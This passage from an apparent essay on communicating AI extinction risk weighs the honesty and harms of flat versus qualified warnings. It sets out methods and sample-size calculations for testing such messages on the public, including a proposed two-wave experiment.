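Even an honest warning can hurt people. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. More than half agreed that "humanity is doomed", and over 45% said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. The survey suggests that many young people can come to believe they have no future, but it wasn't about AI, and it can't separate the effect of exaggerated messages from the effect of climate change itself.

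A speaker can justify causing some distress if the danger is real and the listener can do something about it. Doctors accept this when they tell patients they have cancer. Distress caused by the exaggerated part of a warning is harder to justify, because the listener suffers over something the speaker doesn't believe. The justification also depends on the audience. In the trailer for a 2026 documentary about AI, one speaker says he knows people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". A worried parent who hears this doesn't learn how many such people there are, how likely they think the disaster is, or what anyone could do.

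Fatalism is a related harm. McQueen (2018), in *Wages of Fear*, considers resignation the most serious danger of frightening climate messages, because people who have given up stop acting. She doesn't recommend switching to hope, which can make people complacent, and draws instead on Aristotle's observation that fear makes people deliberate, but that nobody deliberates about a hopeless situation. There is therefore an ethical as well as a practical reason for an AI warning to mention a remedy. An advocate who thinks governments can still prevent the disaster, but doesn't say so, makes listeners more hopeless than the advocate is.

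The most serious accusation is that apocalyptic language encourages violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had reportedly told the makers of a podcast earlier that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". He also reportedly had a manifesto that described humanity's coming destruction and listed AI company heads and other leaders to kill. These details come from an opinion article, not from a court's findings.

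If the reports are accurate, they show that the suspect feared extinction from AI and connected that fear with killing people. Abrams also claims that this mindset led him to the attack, and that the rhetoric around AI may be making such violence worse. The first claim is plausible because the manifesto reportedly gives this motive. The second needs evidence that Abrams doesn't provide, such as which warnings the suspect had heard, whether they changed his plans, and whether attacks of this kind became more common as the warnings spread.

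Abrams's other examples don't supply it. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", carried out a bombing campaign against modern technology for nearly twenty years, long before today's warnings about AI, so people can turn to anti-technology violence without them. The Zizians, a small group that Abrams links to six deaths, did have a leader who came to see AI as a threat to humanity and accepted violence as a way to stop it. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of those people attack anyone, so an apocalyptic belief on its own is a very poor guide to who will become violent. But a warning that reaches millions of people could lead to a death by influencing only one of them, and a survey would never detect an effect that small.

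Adding qualifications might not help much. The suspect's reported statement contained the word "likely", and someone who thinks killing is justified to prevent certain extinction might think the same about probable extinction. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic rhetoric also include a heavily qualified warning, Altman telling a Senate hearing that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism", but doesn't explain how someone who sincerely believes in a large risk could do both.

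Silence would be a poor solution, because it would keep a possibly true warning from everyone to keep it from a few dangerous people. With little effort, advocates can instead say plainly that violence is wrong and would not stop AI development, avoid calling particular engineers or executives murderers, and tell angry listeners about lawful ways to act. Nobody has shown that these steps prevent attacks, but a speaker who believes that laws could still reduce the risk from AI has good reason to say so.

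### Four tests for leaving something out

Based on the arguments above, a writer can ask four questions about a short warning. A warning that fails any of them should be reconsidered, and passing one does not guarantee that it will pass the others.

**Would the speaker endorse the belief that the listener forms?** Misleading truths and softened warnings can fail this test, as well as lies, because it depends on what the listener comes to believe. A message fails if the speaker thinks the risk is 10% and the listener comes away thinking it is nearly certain or nearly zero. "AI will kill everyone" passes for Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, but the same words can fail for a speaker who puts it at 10%.

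**Would the listener object on learning what the speaker cut?** Yampolskiy is sincere when he says "will", but a listener who takes it for the view of scientists in general could reasonably feel misled on learning that half of the researchers in a large survey put the risk at 10% or less. "I believe AI will kill everyone, though most researchers think it's much less likely" would prevent the complaint. Some people will object to any omission, so the writer should imagine a fair-minded listener who knows that a short message can't include everything.

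**Is the full version easy to reach?** The caveats should be one click or one page away, in language the same audience can follow. A video can link to them, and a campaigner can hand a legislator a two-page summary. This is Schneider's idea of writing at several lengths, and it also gives journalists and other trust proxies something to check. But a full version doesn't make a false short one defensible, because the writer knows that most people will read only the headline.

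**Would the speaker accept the same omission from an opponent?** Suppose an executive who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe tells the public, "AI is safe." Most advocates would call this a scandal, although the executive has left out only a 10% chance of being wrong. An advocate with the same estimate who says "AI will kill everyone" has left out a 90% chance. Sandman's asymmetry might justify warning people on weaker evidence than one would need to reassure them, but it doesn't justify claiming more than one believes. Simon's treatment of Schneider also fails this test, since he would hardly have let an environmentalist attribute an invented sentence to him.

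*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a harder case. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the title, under the conditions the book sets out, so it does fairly well on the first question. Some readers would object on learning how many researchers disagree, although most people know that a book's title gives its authors' opinion. The full argument is inside the book. On the last question, an optimist could publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Thrives*. Yudkowsky and Soares would think the optimist dangerously wrong, but they could hardly call the title dishonest if the optimist believed it and gave the reasons inside.

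## Testing a message before it is used

The only way to learn what listeners take away from a warning is to ask them. Advocates often guess instead, or show the draft to colleagues who already know the argument. A fuller test starts with a dozen interviews and can end with a trial on tens of thousands of people. Few campaigns can afford every step, but even the cheap steps catch mistakes the writer can't see.

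### Why experienced campaigners guess wrong

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether political practitioners know which messages work. They measured the effects of 172 texts on 21 political issues in an experiment. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that advocates and politicians had used these texts, and that the experiment had 23,167 participants, some of whom saw no messages. The researchers then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance, and neither long experience nor expertise in the issue made a meaningful difference.

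Other studies have found more skill at predicting which messages will work. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about face masks better than laypeople did, though all three groups overestimated them. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better at picking the most successful interventions, and academics at picking the least successful. It may therefore be worth asking an experienced campaigner for a shortlist of messages, but not for an estimate of how well each will do.

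General theories of persuasion are not much help either. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid the technology company Swayable to test their video advertisements before elections, producing an archive of 617 ads in 146 experiments. The average ad moved stated voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, and in 2020 by 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races. In *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, a list of small corrections to their 2024 article on the archive, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues put the standard deviation of the ads' true effects at 1.4 points in 2018, and at 0.3 and 0.5 points in the two kinds of race in 2020. Ads were therefore commonly 50% more or less effective than the average.

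Tone, messenger, emotion and the use of facts did not reliably predict which ads did best, and features that seemed to help in 2018 often didn't in 2020. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a result from 2025 may be a poor guide to what works after the Hugging Face attack.

Even a widely cited technique from climate communication needs checking before an advocate borrows it, because it may not work. *A Registered Report Megastudy on the Persuasiveness of the Most-Cited Climate Messages* describes five attempts to replicate the results for three highly cited ways of talking about climate change, which produced limited evidence that these messages persuade anyone. A larger test of the ten most-cited approaches on 13,544 Americans found that six had significant effects on several outcomes.

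### Interviews about what people already believe

*Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) starts from the rule that a message about a risk should tell people what they need to know but don't know yet. A mental model is a person's picture of how a danger works, including any mistakes. Researchers compare this picture with one that experts have drawn up, and the differences suggest what the message should cover.

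*Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) explains how to conduct the interviews. The interviewer begins with an open question and follows it with prompts such as "can you tell me more about that?" Specific questions come later because they introduce ideas that people may not have had. In the early 1990s, interviewers who asked people to talk about climate change heard about the ozone hole and aerosol cans, but rarely about energy use. A questionnaire about power stations might have missed this confusion.

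For AI, an interviewer might ask "What have you heard about dangers from AI?" and avoid the words "superintelligence" and "extinction" until the person has run out of things to say. Some people may think that an AI would have to hate humans to harm them, or that someone could always unplug it. If so, a sentence addressing that belief would improve the warning more than another statistic would.

Interviewers also have to resist correcting people, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have found especially hard for subject experts, so advocates should probably have someone else do the interviews. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and more so when their backgrounds differ.

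Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to collect the most common beliefs. If one person in five holds a belief, twelve randomly chosen people have a 93% chance of including at least one who holds it. If only one in twenty holds it, the chance is 46%. A dozen interviews can't show how common a belief is, so researchers follow them with a survey.

The method assumes that the experts' picture is more accurate than the public's, which is a weakness when the subject is AI because experts disagree about whether it could cause extinction. An advocate who draws up the expert picture alone could classify every sceptical answer as a misconception. It would be safer to have a sceptic help draw it up, and to record the disagreement as one of the things people need to know.

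Evidence that the method produces better messages is encouraging but limited. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, found over 100 papers that used the approach. Only 12 compared a finished message with another, and five of those reported assigning people at random. All 12 found some benefit, most often in people's knowledge.

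### Checking what readers understood

Engineers call a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any given year a "100-year flood." According to Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, people think a flood is more likely and more predictable when it is described as a 100-year flood than when it is described as having a 1% chance each year. The phrase is accurate, so engineers would have no reason to suspect a problem unless they asked people how they understood it.

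To check a draft, about twenty people from the intended audience can read it, put it away and answer a few questions in their own words. For a warning that puts the chance of extinction at one in ten within twenty years if governments do nothing, the questions might be:

- What does the speaker think could happen?
- How likely does the speaker think it is, and by when?
- What could prevent it?
- How many experts do you think agree with the speaker?

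The last question is there to catch a conclusion that the text doesn't state, such as that nearly all experts agree.

A larger check needs answers that are easy to score. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-or-false statements to multiple-choice questions, which give more clues to the right answer. But people who repeatedly see a false statement may later remember it as true, so the researcher should give everyone the right answers before they leave.

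A reader can understand a warning and still think it is nonsense, so a comprehension check can't show whether a message persuades anyone. But without one, a later experiment is hard to interpret. If the unqualified and hedged versions of a warning produce the same level of concern, the reason may be that nobody noticed the hedge.

### Focus groups and dial tests

Focus groups, and dial tests like the ones Engagious ran, are good for finding sentences that people laugh at, get annoyed by or can't follow. Participants may also suggest better wording.

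Neither focus groups nor dial tests reveal much about persuasion. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against using focus groups to study individual beliefs, because participants tend not to voice beliefs the others don't share. In a group that finds the idea of extinction silly, the one person it frightens may say nothing. A dial test records only how listeners feel about a sentence.

Researchers differ on how closely liking a message is related to being persuaded by it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, write that judgements of a message's persuasiveness rarely correlate with its actual effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that the two often go together, but that a better-liked message doesn't necessarily change attitudes. On either view, a campaign that picks its slogan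 from a focus group is assuming, without testing, that the slogan people prefer will persuade them.

### How many people an experiment needs

A message experiment needs a control group to show whether a message works, and a group for each wording to show whether one works better than another.

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. This 80% is called the experiment's power. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

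n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Since the formula divides by d squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570.

The hedging experiments showed that effects this small are realistic. The estimated effect of giving a range on trust in the source was 0.03, and detecting an effect of that size would take over 17,000 people per group.

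Researchers can use smaller samples if they ask the same questions before and after the message. Much of the variation in people's answers comes from what they already thought, and the first set of answers lets researchers subtract some of it. If the answers before and after have a correlation of r, the required sample shrinks to (1 − r²) of its original size, so a correlation of 0.7 reduces it to 51%. But people who have just answered questions about AI extinction may guess what the study is about, so it helps to ask about several other subjects too, or to ask the first set of questions a few days earlier.

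Advocates often want to know whether the best wording depends on the speaker. A two-by-two design, which pairs each of two wordings with each of two speakers to make four groups, can test this. Suppose a flat claim lowers trust in a campaigner by 0.3 and trust in a professor by 0.1. The difference, 0.2, is called an interaction.

To measure the overall effect of wording, researchers can pool the data for both speakers and compare the half of the sample that received one wording with the half that received the other. To measure the interaction between wording and speaker, they have to estimate the effect of wording separately for each speaker, using half the sample each time, and subtract one estimate from the other. The margin of error is then twice as large as for the overall effect, so researchers need four times the total sample to detect an interaction of the same size.

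| What the experiment should detect | Total sample | Total with a pre-test correlated 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 between two wordings | 780 | 400 |
| A difference of 0.1 between two wordings | 3,140 | 1,600 |
| An interaction of 0.2 between wording and speaker | 3,140 | 1,600 |

These figures count only people who finish the study. An experiment that is too small can still produce a significant result, but only if it overestimates the difference. With 100 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.1, any significant result in the right direction will be at least about 2.8 times as large as the true difference.

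### Testing ten messages at once

A campaign may write ten warnings and keep the one that scores best. Suppose that none of them has any effect, and that each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten correctly appear useless is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60%. There is therefore a 40% chance that at least one useless message will look like a success. (The usual two-sided test divides the 5% equally between false successes and false failures. The chance of at least one false success is then about 22%, which is still high.)

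If all ten messages share a control group, their results aren't fully independent. A control group that is unusually calm by chance will make every message look more alarming than it is, so ten successes are weaker evidence than they seem.

Researchers can require stronger evidence for each message. If they accept only a 0.5% risk of a false positive for each of the ten, the risk of at least one false positive falls to about 5%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 670 people per group instead of 390.

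Even when every message works, the top-scoring message's measured effect is usually higher than its true effect. Suppose ten warnings each raise concern by 0.1, and each is read by 200 people and compared with a control group of 200. The measured effects will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 0.21 on average, twice the true figure. A campaign that then uses the top-scoring message should still expect it to raise concern by only 0.1.

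*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports tests of several messages about COVID-19. An appeal to reciprocity at first looked better than a standard public health message, but it showed no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. They suggest that the earlier result may have been a false positive, though Americans' views of the pandemic may also have hardened in the meantime.

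A campaign can guard against overestimating the winning message's effect by testing it again on new people and using only the second result as the estimate. A second test costs far less than sending a useless message to a million people.

### Weeks later, and outside the survey

People who answer questions straight after reading a warning still have it fresh in their minds. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, 5,198 people watched either an unrelated video or one of a teacher arguing for letting unauthorised immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition, or discussed the subject with an AI chatbot. The chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later the effect was 0.21 points, a little over half as large, and the effect of the teacher's video had faded by about the same proportion.

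Election campaigns face a similar problem. According to Good Authority, a political science site, they can persuade voters months in advance but don't yet know how to make the change last. An AI campaign that hopes to influence a vote in June should give little weight to a result measured three minutes after people read the message in January.

Some participants drop out before completing a follow-up survey, as about a third did in the Chen experiment. If those who drop out are mainly the people a message annoyed, the message will look better than it was, so researchers need to check that every group lost similar numbers and similar kinds of people.

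It also matters whether researchers measure what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models talked to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who said they would sign then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails. The researchers counted only those who finished. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

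The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying plenty of facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points against 23.7 for the best. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, though with so few conditions the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. So an advocate can't assume that the most convincing warning will also get the most people to act.

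Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. A campaign should decide whether it wants to win new supporters or get existing ones to act before it chooses what to measure.

These participants were paid to read the warnings, whereas most people scroll past them. Suppose 2% of the people who see one version's headline read on, and the message persuades 5% of those readers. With a second version, 6% read on and 3% of them are persuaded. The first version would do better in a survey, but if 10,000 people saw each headline, the first would persuade 10 people and the second 18.

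Effects are also much smaller in real life than in surveys. For the 2020 races below the presidency, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an ad's effect in the survey was about 100 times its effect in the field. The ranking of messages may carry over to real campaigns better than the size of their effects, but researchers would have to test many ads in the field to find out.

In a field test, a campaign sends different versions of a message to randomly chosen people on a mailing list, or to different towns, and counts what they do. If 1% normally sign a petition, the campaign needs about 43,000 people per version to reliably detect a rise to 1.2%. The result is hard to dismiss because it measures what people actually did. It seldom explains why they acted, and it doesn't show whether those who ignored the message now trust the sender less.

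### An experiment on flat and qualified warnings

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle much of the dispute about unqualified AI warnings. It would need about 4,000 people, in five groups of 800. Four groups would read a short warning, and the fifth would read an unrelated text of the same length.

The flat version would include the sentences "Superintelligent AI will kill everyone. By the end of March, an AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers." The qualified version would read "I think there's a one-in-ten chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. I'd put the chance at one in four that an AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers by the end of March." The rest of the text, including the reasons and the proposed remedy, would be the same in both. Both versions need the March forecast because participants can't see a forecast of extinction proved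 wrong during a study. If only one version also included a condition or mentioned disagreement, researchers couldn't tell which qualification mattered.

Half of each version's readers would see it attributed to a university computer scientist, and half to a campaigner. The experiments on bad advice described earlier suggest that people forgive a failure more readily when their trust had rested on the speaker's competence, so the campaigner should later lose more trust than the scientist.

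Nobody could sincerely hold both views, so the researchers would have to invent the speakers and tell participants at the end that they had done so. They would also need approval from an ethics board, since some participants would read that everyone is going to die.

In January, after reading, participants would report:

1. what chance they think the speaker gives to extinction, as a check on comprehension;
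2. what chance they give it themselves;
3. how far they think the speaker knows the subject, says what they really think, and cares about people like them, as three separate ratings.

They could then go to a separate website and sign a real petition for independent safety tests. The organisers should hold the signatures until the study ends, so that anyone who regrets signing because of an invented speaker can withdraw.

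In April, assuming no AI agent has shut down a hospital's computers, the researchers would remind half of each group, chosen at random, of the speaker's exact words and tell them that no such shutdown has happened. The other half would read something unrelated. Everyone who had read a warning would then rate the speaker again. The plan should also allow for the prediction coming true, in which case the study would measure how being right affects the speaker's ratings. To study how people respond to a revised prediction, the researchers could also give some of the reminded people a new date and an explanation from the speaker, but splitting the groups again would require a larger sample.

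With 1,600 readers of each wording, the January survey could detect a difference of 0.1 in belief or trust, or a rise in signing from 10% to about 13%. The April comparison is an interaction, since it tests whether trust in the flat speaker falls more after the failure than trust in the qualified one. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 1,600 returning readers, half of the original 3,200, if their January and April ratings correlate at 0.7, and about 2,360 if the correlation is only 0.5.

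Both sides should commit themselves to predictions before the study begins. Based on their arguments, these might be:

| Measure | Defenders of flat claims should expect | Critics should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Many readers of the qualified version remember "hardly any chance" | Most of them remember about one in ten |
| Readers' own estimate | Clearly higher after the flat version | Little difference |
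| Trust in January | No loss for the flat speaker | Lower ratings for honesty |
| Signatures | At least 3 points more for the flat version | No more for the flat version |
| Trust in April | The failure costs both speakers about the same | The flat speaker loses at least 0.2 more |

Critics could still have a case if the January results went against them, because people often believe a confident speaker until something goes wrong. Defenders could respond to a loss in April by arguing that a signature was worth the lost trust. To avoid picking a winner from a dozen results, the two sides should agree to decide the matter by signatures and the April trust ratings, and use the other measures only to help explain it.

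A higher estimate of the risk isn't automatically a success, because a message can frighten readers more than the speaker intended.

### How tests mislead

Noah Wilson, an advocate for public outreach about AI risk, posted a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked how it affected their concern. Of the participants, 79% said they were more concerned, which he presented as a definitive finding that such texts can influence people. Because he was open about his methods, the pilot is a useful example of several common problems.

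- It had no control group. Everyone read a warning, so nobody knows how many people would have reported more concern after reading about something else.
- Participants could easily guess the purpose. When someone hands you a text about a danger and asks whether you are now more concerned, the polite answer is yes. It is better to ask about the danger itself and compare groups, among questions on other subjects.
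- The sample was not typical. Twenty participants were friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys. Even random assignment can't make volunteers resemble voters.
- The outcomes were self-reported changes in concern and in support for regulation. The pilot can't show whether anyone would do anything about it.

Wilson also cited a Cohen's f of 0.228 as evidence that reading changed people's minds. But that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much people changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

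If a campaign tests twenty messages and publishes only the three best, readers can't tell how much luck contributed to those results. Researchers can prevent this by registering their plan in advance and publishing every message and result. The Swayable archive is unusually informative because it includes every experiment of the relevant kind, whatever the outcome.

The sponsor may also have a stake in the result. An organisation that raises money with extinction warnings would like a test to show that they work, and an AI company that they backfire. Either can bias the test without faking anything, by writing a clumsy version of the message it dislikes. A sceptic and an advocate could run the experiment together, each writing the version they believe in and approving the other's wording before participants read it.

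Cost is not a serious obstacle. Wilson paid $125.71 for his 80 recruits, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, 4,000 people would cost around $6,300, though a longer questionnaire and a second survey would cost more.
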